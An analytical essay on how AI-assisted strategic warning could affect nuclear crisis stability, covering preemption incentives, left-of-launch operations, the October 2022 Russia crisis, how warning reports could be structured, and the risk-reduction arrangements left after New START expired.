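The other five features are intrusive, destructive, clandestine, vulnerable and dual-use. A surveillance drone over an adversary's territory, for instance, is both intrusive and vulnerable. The adversary might mistake it for the start of an attack and shoot it down, and the state that sent it would then have to accept the loss or escalate.

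Hersman and colleagues think software that only predicts could be dangerous even though it can't destroy a launcher, because leaders who foresee a mobilisation may want to act before their opportunity passes. They also warn that a country whose rival can predict its moves may feel more pressure to use its weapons before it loses them.

This "use or lose" pressure is real, but firing missiles before an enemy can destroy them protects a country only if those missiles destroy weapons that would otherwise hit it. North Korea couldn't disarm the United States, so its losses would probably be about as bad after striking first as after being struck. Its leaders might still fire to shock an invader into stopping or to make sure the invader suffered, especially if they expected to lose their whole force within an hour.

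### When warning data become targeting data

An image that reveals a launcher's unusual movement also records where the launcher was and when. That information may be enough for warning, but an attacker needs to know where each launcher will be when a weapon arrives.

Half an hour after a satellite photographs a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If sensors updated its position every three minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search in both cases. Satellites that pass every six hours can therefore support warning but are almost useless for attacking a moving launcher. More satellites, automatic requests for a second look and faster fusion of sensor data would improve warning, but they would also bring a state closer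 to continuous tracking.

The country being watched would have trouble telling which purpose the sensors served. Suppose Russian leaders expected to lose 80 after striking first and 90 after being struck, which gives a threshold of 0.89. If they came to believe that American sensors could find most of their mobile missiles, they might fear a far more damaging American attack. Raising *S* from 90 to 120 would lower their threshold to 0.67. The tracking system would make a first strike look better to both countries, by lowering *R* for the United States and raising *S* for Russia.

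Ellsberg described a similar effect in 1960, when the United States was considering fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. Ellsberg concluded that they would lower the critical risk on both sides, and he thought the fears that Schelling described would matter most when both sides' critical risks were low.

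Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will soon make such attacks practical. Drones and fast data processing could help an attacker track mobile launchers almost in real time. But the attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, send their locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved again, while the adversary tried to hide them.

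The numbers support this caution for a force as large as Russia's, which has 198 mobile ICBMs. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, about ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be roughly one in 26,000. If a country had only ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 60 per cent, and a leader who already expected to be attacked might find those odds tempting.

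Horowitz adds that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. AI systems already do this, so we can't take much reassurance from the expectation that software will improve slowly. Physical limits are a stronger reason for reassurance, because aircraft and missiles take time to reach a target and better software doesn't by itself improve the sensors' batteries or communications.

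### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" operations aim to stop missiles before they fly. The name comes from a timeline on which everything before launch lies to the left. They include bombing launchers, jamming communications and disrupting command networks with cyber attacks.

CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* argues for using AI to help stop missiles before launch. A launch is the last step in a long sequence, and each earlier step gives the defender something to attack. Software could search images for launch sites, predict the adversary's next move and help commanders respond sooner. The article presents this as a possible alternative to intercepting missiles in flight, but acknowledges that mistakes and misinterpretation could cause escalation.

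Striking first is attractive because a missile on the ground is a slower target than a warhead in space, and destroying one launcher could prevent several launches. A cyber attack might delay a launch without killing anyone. If a small nuclear state really were about to fire and its few launchers were in known places, stopping the launch might save a city.

But an attack on missiles that haven't been launched is still preemption, and it depends on strategic warning being right. Leaders may not see it as preemption if the first step is a cyber attack or a conventional raid. *R* may seem small to them because they aren't using nuclear weapons. Hersman and colleagues note that such moves may appeal to leaders because they look controllable, at least at first.

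American doctrine for attacking missiles on the ground, as CSIS describes it, includes striking launch systems, suppressing air defences and clearing enemy aircraft from the area. If the adversary's radars went blank and its missile bases came under attack, its leaders couldn't know whether the attacker wanted to stop one launch or destroy their whole force. Their own estimate of *p* might jump from 0.05 to nearly 1. Attacks on the command network could be especially dangerous, because leaders who feared being cut off might allow local commanders to launch on their own authority.

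Preparing for such operations could also reduce the warning they depend on. A state that expected attacks on its launchers might disperse them earlier in every crisis, keep warheads attached to missiles in peacetime or use more decoys. Analysts would then have fewer signs to watch for.

Left-of-launch attacks are therefore most plausible against a very small force, and only if the attacker has much better evidence than an unusual movement. Against Russia, they would probably leave many nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders who had just been attacked.

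### Secure forces and the rarity of preemption

Weapons that an attacker can't destroy are the main protection against a first strike prompted by ambiguous signs. If the adversary has enough of them, striking first prevents little damage and *R* stays close to *S*. With an *R* ÷ *S* of 0.9, even an 80 per cent chance of being attacked wouldn't make a first strike the better choice. Schelling considered a balance stable if each side could still strike back after being hit, which equal numbers of weapons don't guarantee.

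He showed how this might favour larger forces. Suppose a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. An attacker would need just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below that level, more than 800 for a force of 400 and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. The calculation is less reassuring for missiles in silos today, because one attacking missile can carry several accurate warheads. It also assumes that the attacker knows where every target is.

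Submarines at sea are likely to survive a first strike because an attacker usually can't find them. Schelling thought Americans should hope that Soviet missile submarines would be hard to find too, so that neither government felt pressed to strike first. AI could help search for submarines with underwater drones and sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz thinks reliable tracking is still unlikely because small drones have little power, communication is difficult under water, and covering even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

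The historical record is also encouraging. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), which Horowitz and colleagues cite, Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He attributed their rarity partly to the political harm a state suffers by attacking first. His count excludes preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it fears being weaker in several years, not because it expects an attack within days.

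The 1967 war fits the rule well, because Israel had both alarming signs and an unusually good opportunity to strike first. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, so Israeli leaders had reason to fear an attack, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Egypt's aircraft were on known airfields, where Israel destroyed most of them in a few hours.

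Israel made the opposite choice six years later. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its leaders were almost certain that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed an air strike on Syria, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because Israel might lose American support if it fired first. For Meir, the risk of losing that support made *R* too high even with *p* close to 1.

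Moral objections can also raise *R*. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, says the most important reason it didn't was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. Such an attack would have been preventive war, so this restraint is only indirect evidence of what a president would do if they believed an enemy attack was hours away.

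These cases make a deliberate nuclear first strike on ambiguous evidence seem unlikely. They can't show how unlikely, because none of Reiter's three wars began with one nuclear-armed state attacking another's nuclear forces. Very few leaders have had both a frightening warning and a real chance of disarming a nuclear enemy. If better tracking made that combination more common, these cases would be a less reliable guide to the risk.

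Better information can also make a strike less likely. Horowitz and colleagues argue that decision-support systems could reassure leaders that no attack is coming and make surprise harder to achieve, which would reduce the reasons to preempt. Schelling made a related argument about President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal, which would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air. He thought a country that wasn't planning an attack should want its adversary to see that for itself.

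Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear crises more or less stable. He suggests that states unsure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation.

He also expects trust in military AI to change over time. Leaders may at first trust it too much, then too little after accidents or disappointments, and only later learn what it can do. Leaders who trust it too little might ignore a system that has correctly identified a false warning. Too much trust might convince them that AI has given them a surveillance advantage, and they might then take more chances in a crisis. If impressive results from exercises convinced a president that *R* ÷ *S* was 0.4 when it was really 0.9, and an alarm then raised *p* to 0.5, the president would expect a first strike to reduce the loss from 50 to 40. A first strike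 would actually bring a loss of 90.

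## What could leaders do with earlier warning without worsening the crisis?

Leaders can most safely use earlier warning to gather evidence, talk to their allies and the adversary, and quietly prepare to protect civilians. None of these steps requires changing nuclear forces. In October 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, they relied almost entirely on such steps. Arming or moving nuclear forces is riskier, but a government can't always avoid it, because some weapons would survive an attack only if they had already left their bases.

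### The main responses compared

In an RSIS commentary, Dennis Phua proposes four questions for leaders about to act on an AI system's warning. Will others see the response? Can the government reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it close off options before leaders understand what is happening? The table mainly covers the first two questions, and its times are rough estimates because governments publish few figures.

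| Response | Time it takes | Can leaders reverse it? | How it could look to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | Minutes to search existing data, hours for a satellite pass, days for an informant | Yes | Usually invisible, but spy flights may look like a search for targets |
| Send a private message | Minutes by telephone, days for a meeting | Only by sending another message | A question, a reassurance or a threat, depending on the wording |
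| Consult allies | Hours to days | Yes, unless it leaks | A coalition forming |
| Tell the public | Hours to days | No | An accusation, or an excuse for attacking |
| Protect civilians | Days to weeks for supplies, hours to days for evacuation | Supplies yes, evacuation only at great cost | Prudence if small, expectation of war if large |
| Protect leaders | Minutes to hours | Yes | Preparation to fight a nuclear war |
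| Disperse forces | Hours for aircraft, days for submarines | Yes, over hours or days | Protection, or preparation to attack |
| Raise alert | Minutes to order, hours to days to complete | Yes, but standing down leaves forces exposed | Preparation to attack |

Leaders could try to learn whether the launchers' crews had received live warheads, or whether the adversary had dispersed its forces in the same way during its last exercise. Either answer would be more useful than further photographs of the same launchers. Software could search existing records of the exercise in minutes, and nobody outside the government would notice.

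A private message gives an adversary that moved its forces out of fear a chance to explain. It also tells an adversary planning a surprise attack that its attack would no longer be a surprise. But a message can reveal what the sender has seen. India learned from such a disclosure how to hide its nuclear test preparations from American satellites. Asking about an unusual movement reveals less than listing everything the satellites photographed, and it sounds less threatening.

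Public disclosure can spoil a plan that depends on a false pretext. But an accused leader may find it harder to back down in public, and if no attack follows, people may not believe the next warning.

The risks of civil protection measures depend heavily on their scale. A government can stock medicines and train hospital staff without causing much alarm. Ordering millions of people out of cities might save far more lives if an attack came, but people would die in the rush, and the adversary might conclude that the government expected war within hours. Sending one or two of a president's successors out of the capital would help the government survive and attract much less attention than moving all of them.

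### Bombers and the final minutes

American bombers already depend on strategic warning. For much of the Cold War, the United States kept some of them armed on the ground with crews nearby, so that they could take off within minutes of a missile warning. President George H. W. Bush ended this continuous alert in September 1991, and the bombers now normally carry no nuclear weapons. Arming them would probably take hours or days, far too long once missiles were in flight. Crews might save some unarmed bombers by taking off at once, but they couldn't use them to retaliate.

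Faster analysis could determine whether leaders have enough time to disperse bombers before an attack. In the earlier example of an adversary that moves its warheads 72 hours before attacking, the president had 51.5 hours to decide with machine analysis and 32 hours without it. If arming and dispersing the bombers took 36 hours, they could be ready in time only with machine analysis, and the president would have 15.5 hours to decide whether to begin.

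The government could also use that time to start with steps that are harder to see, such as recalling crews from leave and checking the aircraft. Loading weapons and flying to other airfields could wait for better evidence. But crews can't stay at full readiness for weeks. When they stand down, the bombers become vulnerable again, so an early alert could leave the president under pressure to act before the alert ended.

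Even with extra days of strategic warning, the president would have less than ten minutes to respond if the adversary launched its missiles. But advisers could have explained the options beforehand, and everyone could already be near a secure telephone.

Earlier warning could make those minutes more dangerous, because it changes how a president interprets a launch report. Suppose the sensors produce a report that is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If the president had put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000, the report would raise it to only about 1 per cent. If several days of alarming intelligence had already raised the estimate to one in 20, the same report would raise it to about 98 per cent. A false strategic warning could therefore make a false missile warning much more convincing. Officials would need to tell the president how much of the final estimate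 came from the sensors and how much from the earlier intelligence.

### Could a state rely less on launch on warning?

In principle, a state that trusted its strategic warning could feel less need to launch on warning, because it would expect to have time to protect its forces. Suppose a country wants at least 200 warheads to survive any attack. It has 400 in silos, 150 on submarines at sea and 300 on submarines in port. A surprise attack that destroyed the submarines in port and nine-tenths of the silo warheads would leave 190, so the country's leaders would be tempted to fire the silo missiles before the attack landed.

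With two days' warning, they could send the other submarines to sea, and 490 warheads would survive. That would let them wait to see whether a missile warning was real. But if strategic warning detected only four attacks in five, the fifth would still leave them with 190 warheads, as would an attack without visible preparations. Keeping one more submarine, with 50 warheads, at sea all the time would be more reliable, because at least 240 warheads would survive even without warning.

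There is a case for relying less on launch on warning even without better intelligence. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. It also points out that Russia would have emptied many of its own silos to carry out the attack, leaving the United States fewer targets to hit in return.

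They support a policy called "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. After a missile warning, the president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would still stand if the president died or lost contact with the forces, which would reduce the pressure to launch immediately.

A false alarm could coincide with a communications failure, leaving the president unable to cancel the launch order. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an attacker might fake signals in several systems and then cut communications. They reply that the president could probably still get through, because in a false alarm no real attack would have destroyed the other communication links. That is reasonable if the failure is accidental, but less reassuring if a skilled adversary caused it. A simpler policy would be to give no launch order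 until there was proof of an attack, and to depend on submarines and surviving commanders to retaliate.

Strategic warning is most useful to a government whose nuclear forces could survive an attack that came without warning. If a government gave up launch on warning only because it expected several days' notice, one missed warning could leave it with too few weapons to retaliate.

### October 2022

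In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian forces recaptured much of the Kharkiv region and threatened to trap thousands of Russian soldiers near the southern city of Kherson. Sanger (2024), in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*, reports that American intelligence intercepted frequent conversations about nuclear weapons within the Russian military, some involving the units that would move or deploy the weapons. In one conversation, Sanger writes, a very senior commander discussed the logistics of detonating a weapon on the battlefield.

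Officials mostly feared a small, short-range weapon used against Ukraine, not a missile attack on the United States. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which summarises a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, says that a late-September assessment raised the estimated chance of nuclear use from 5–10 per cent to 50 per cent.

The 50 per cent estimate applied only if Russia suffered a particular military disaster, and accounts differ about which one. In Woodward's account, the condition was that Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian soldiers in Kherson. Sanger says it was a collapse of Russian lines that threatened Crimea, and adds that nobody knew how to judge the estimate's accuracy. Hennigan (2024), in The New York Times, also says it was a Ukrainian advance towards Crimea.

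The condition matters because the overall chance of nuclear use is much lower than the chance if the disaster happens. If the disaster had a one-in-five chance of happening, and the chance of nuclear use was 50 per cent if it did and 5 per cent if it didn't, the overall chance would be 14 per cent. A summary that reported the 50 per cent without the condition would overstate the risk more than threefold.

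The United States also watched for movements of Russia's nuclear forces. A senior official told Sciutto that the government never saw the steps it would have expected before a nuclear strike (*US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*). But the official said it was "not one hundred percent clear" that the government would have known about one weapon or a very small number.

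The lack of movement was therefore only partly reassuring. If the Americans would have detected just four in ten preparations for such a small strike, seeing none would have lowered an estimated 10 per cent chance of a strike only to about 6 per cent. Better image analysis could have helped detect preparations, but the alarm came from intercepted conversations.

Some American officials thought those conversations showed that the Russians were genuinely considering nuclear use, while others thought the conversations didn't yet show any intent (Bugos, 2022, *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*). President Putin had not taken part.

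The warning left about seven weeks for diplomacy before the US and Russian intelligence chiefs met in mid-November. On 21 October the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. The Pentagon said publicly that Austin had stressed the importance of keeping lines of communication open. A US official later confirmed that the call was meant to warn Russia against using nuclear weapons, according to ABC News. The mild public statement let Austin be blunt in private without forcing Shoigu to answer in public.

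Two days later Shoigu called four NATO defence ministers and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites. On 3 November the agency announced that the inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Inviting them was an especially good response because it weakened a false pretext and could also have reassured any Russian officials who believed the story.

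President Biden asked China's leader, Xi Jinping, to help dissuade Putin, and American diplomats encouraged India to do the same. China and India both publicly opposed nuclear use. One official told Sciutto that this may have affected Russian thinking, but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively."

On 14 November Biden's CIA director, William Burns, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara. Naryshkin apparently thought Burns had come to negotiate an armistice, and it took some time to correct him. Burns then warned him of the consequences of nuclear use, and Naryshkin swore that Putin did not intend it, Sanger reports. Such a misunderstanding would have been very difficult to clear up in the few minutes after a missile launch.

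Meanwhile, the US government planned its response to an attack. Four days after Russia invaded, the White House had set up a "Tiger Team" to prepare for Russian nuclear use, according to Hennigan. During the crisis, experts at US Strategic Command wrote daily assessments of the conditions that might lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Officials discussed each option and Russia's likely reply with Biden, but he was not supposed to commit to a response, according to Outlook India's *Excerpts From 'War'* (2024).

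The United States sent medical supplies and radiation detectors through Poland, along with equipment for collecting debris that could show where a weapon had come from. A Russian officer who believed the dirty-bomb story might have taken even a seemingly harmless delivery of radiation detectors as evidence for it, much as KGB officers in the 1980s reported blood drives as signs of a coming attack.

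The public messages were less careful. On 6 October Biden told donors that the world faced a risk of "Armageddon". The next day the White House press secretary said the government had no indications that Russia was preparing for imminent nuclear use and denied that new intelligence had prompted the remark, according to AFP's *No 'indications' of Russian nuclear use despite Biden warning* (2022). But in Sanger's account, the remark stemmed directly from the intercepts. A foreign government that heard both statements would have struggled to tell how worried Washington was.

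The White House said it had no reason to change America's nuclear posture. On 26 October Putin oversaw Russia's annual Grom exercise, a simulated massive nuclear strike that included two missile launches. The United States still responded to Russia's signals almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. CSIS warns that if Russian leaders sincerely feared the West, bomber patrols or a higher alert could have convinced them that an attack was imminent.

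This restraint seems to have been wise, but we can't tell whether it prevented a nuclear strike. Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson by 9 November, so the disaster that officials feared never happened. Burns said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", according to NZ Herald. Much of the other evidence comes from anonymous officials who helped manage the crisis and had reason to make their handling of it look good. The likely target was Ukraine, and a president who thought missiles might hit American cities would find it much harder to leave the bombers unarmed.

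Another objection to the diplomatic response is that a government may talk about nuclear weapons more often if doing so reliably brings calls from Washington and limits on aid to its opponent. American officials tried to avoid rewarding the threat by spelling out its consequences, and Austin told Shoigu that the United States might reconsider its limits on weapons for Ukraine.

### What a report to leaders should contain

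A warning report should begin with what sensors or people recorded, then explain what analysts infer from it. In the earlier convoy example, the report might begin with the eight heavy vehicles a satellite recorded outside a bunker at 1.10 a.m. It would add how often the site had been that busy before, what the satellite couldn't see and what American forces had been doing that week. The estimated chance of an attack would come last, with any conditions in the same sentence.

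This ordering won't help a president who reads only the last line. The distinction is also not entirely clear, because even a count of eight vehicles depends on software that may have mistaken a shadow for a lorry. The report should include the image and the detector's known error rate. Intercepts need similar care, because analysts may know exactly what a commander said without knowing whether it was an order, part of an exercise or a boast.

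The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made a more ambitious proposal in 1990, after reviewing how American agencies had misjudged the Soviet war scare. On the most important questions, it wanted analysts to describe a few rival explanations and give each two weights, one for its probability and one for the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

The Board gave three possible explanations for Soviet behaviour in 1983. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop new American missiles. They might have been exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle and a weak economy at home. Or they might really have believed that the United States was seeking enough superiority to strike first. The Board wrote that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought the last explanation the least likely, but that wrongly rejecting it would have been by far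 the most dangerous mistake.

The same analysis would suit Russia's dirty-bomb claims. CSIS identifies five explanations for them, and several could be true at once. The probabilities and losses below are invented and are based on the simplifying assumption that only one explanation is true.

| Explanation for the claims | Probability | Loss if wrongly rejected | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
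| Russia is preparing to use a nuclear weapon | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Russia sincerely fears a dirty bomb | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| Russia is making a veiled nuclear threat | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Russia is distracting attention from something else | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Russia is frightening its own public to win support | 35% | 2 | 0.7 |

If a report gave only the most probable explanation, that the claims were domestic propaganda, the president might do nothing. The full table shows that the first two explanations deserve most of the attention, and they call for different responses. A stern warning might deter a government planning a nuclear strike, but a bomber alert could terrify one that sincerely feared a plot. Inspections and a private call make sense in both cases.

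The losses used in this method are guesses, and one extreme guess can dominate the result. If an analyst set the loss from a missed attack at 10,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of attack would produce the same score as the first row. Analysts could also list so many possibilities that they could never be wrong. A language model could make this worse by writing 20 plausible explanations in a minute, so somebody would have to remove those that no evidence could tell apart.

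The Board thought it was worse for analysts to try to reach one strong conclusion, because they then tend to assume that tomorrow will be like today and that adversaries think as they do. It didn't want rival agencies to compete in a debate, and it doubted that reorganising them would help. It thought reports would improve only if policymakers insisted on this kind of assessment.

### Rules within a government

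Warning software should be separate from software that chooses targets. A warning office needs to know that 12 of 18 launchers have left a garrison, but it doesn't need their live positions. If its reports omitted the positions, the president could consider what the movement meant without also seeing an opportunity to destroy the launchers.

This separation would be hard to maintain. The same satellites serve both purposes, and Phua notes that the Maven Smart System already supports both tracking and decisions. A president could order officials to connect two separate systems within hours, and an adversary couldn't verify that they were separate. The rule would mainly keep a government from acting too hastily. Some officials would still need to review the two systems' combined effect before a crisis.

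Governments could also decide in advance how much evidence each response requires. They might let software request another image without human approval but require an analyst to check the result before anyone called the adversary. Before visibly changing their own nuclear forces, they might require at least two kinds of evidence that a single exercise or cover story couldn't explain. Phua similarly suggests procedures that distinguish internal alerts and reversible steps from visible troop movements, public statements and commitments to allies.

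Written standards would make restraint like Leonard Perroots's during Able Archer depend less on who was on duty.

An adversary that learned the standards could try to stay just below them, and a real attack might produce evidence that nobody had anticipated. Officials might also raise the alert automatically once they had two sources. It would be better to treat the standard as a minimum, so that leaders could always ask for more evidence. They would also need a way to act on less evidence, provided that a named official recorded why the usual standard didn't fit. CSIS recommends that an interagency planning group work through ambiguous nuclear crises beforehand, including simultaneous ones, and involve allies.

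### What remains between the United States and Russia

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and has not been replaced. Six days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said his country would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). This informal restraint doesn't restore the messages exchanged under the treaty, which helped each side interpret the other's movements.

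| Arrangement | What it does | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New START notices | Told each side about missile tests, movements and other changes | Ended; Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 |
| 1988 launch agreement | Requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Apparently still in force |
| 1989 exercise agreement | Requires 14 days' notice of one major bomber exercise a year | Unclear |
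| US risk reduction centre | Exchanges messages around the clock | Created in 1988; very little traffic by 2023 |
| High-level military dialogue | Lets commanders talk directly | Both sides agreed in February 2026 to restore it |
| Russia–China launch agreement | Requires notice of missile launches | Extended until 2030 |

The 1988 agreement is separate from New START. In June 2023, after New START's notices had stopped, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that both countries would keep the 1988 agreement, TASS reported. Neither government appears to have left it since. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) says the parties are no longer bound by any New START obligations but doesn't mention the 1988 agreement. The agreement is therefore probably still in force, though it would be useful for both governments to confirm this publicly.

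The Cold War-era deal on missile test notices may cover less than New START did. Ryabkov wouldn't say whether it applied to every missile test that Russia used to announce under New START, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). Launch notices help mainly with tactical warning, by preventing a government from mistaking a test for an attack. The notices that ended were more useful for strategic warning. For example, New START required 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

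The risk reduction centre in Washington used to handle more than 1,000 messages a year about the testing, movement and maintenance of Russian weapons. In 2023 it received fewer than a dozen, Hennigan reports. Without those messages, analysts have more movements to explain for themselves, and software has fewer labelled examples of harmless activity.

Notices can't prove that an activity is harmless, because an attacker can lie. In the earlier example, a convoy at a Russian depot had a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose Russia announced three-quarters of its ordinary convoys in advance, but would falsely announce half of its attack convoys as exercises. An unannounced convoy would then have a ratio of 40, and an announced one about 13. The notices would help analysts decide which convoy to investigate first, but an announced convoy would still deserve attention.

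Governments also tend to abandon these arrangements when relations are bad, which is when they need them most. In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry criticised a call by the United States and 40 other countries for broader rules, under which states would give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports the ministry as saying that Russia didn't consider the call addressed to it. Russia may think its existing agreements with the United States and China are enough. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, said in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that launch notices remained essential after New START.

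Direct contact may be easier to restore than a treaty. Hours after New START expired, the Pentagon said the United States and Russia would re-establish the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Officials can lie over a hotline, and Shoigu's calls about a dirty bomb made American officials more worried, but the calls also meant they could answer him the same day. A line that commanders test regularly, with interpreters ready, would at least prevent a technical delay from looking like a refusal to talk.

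Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for missile warning. This could show each side how the other checks an alarm, and a similar exchange about strategic warning might reveal which military exercises cause the most concern. Governments would resist sharing details that could help an attacker avoid detection, but they could explain their general rules, such as requiring human analysts to check every machine alert, without revealing the sensors or thresholds.

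Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer suggests extending that commitment to all nuclear-armed states. That would be useful, but it wouldn't cover software used to judge whether an adversary is preparing to attack. She also proposes that these states discuss their military uses of AI, which could include warning software. A promise never to raise nuclear alert on a machine's assessment alone would be more relevant to such software. Other governments couldn't verify this promise, but officers who knew the rule would have a reason to stop and check.
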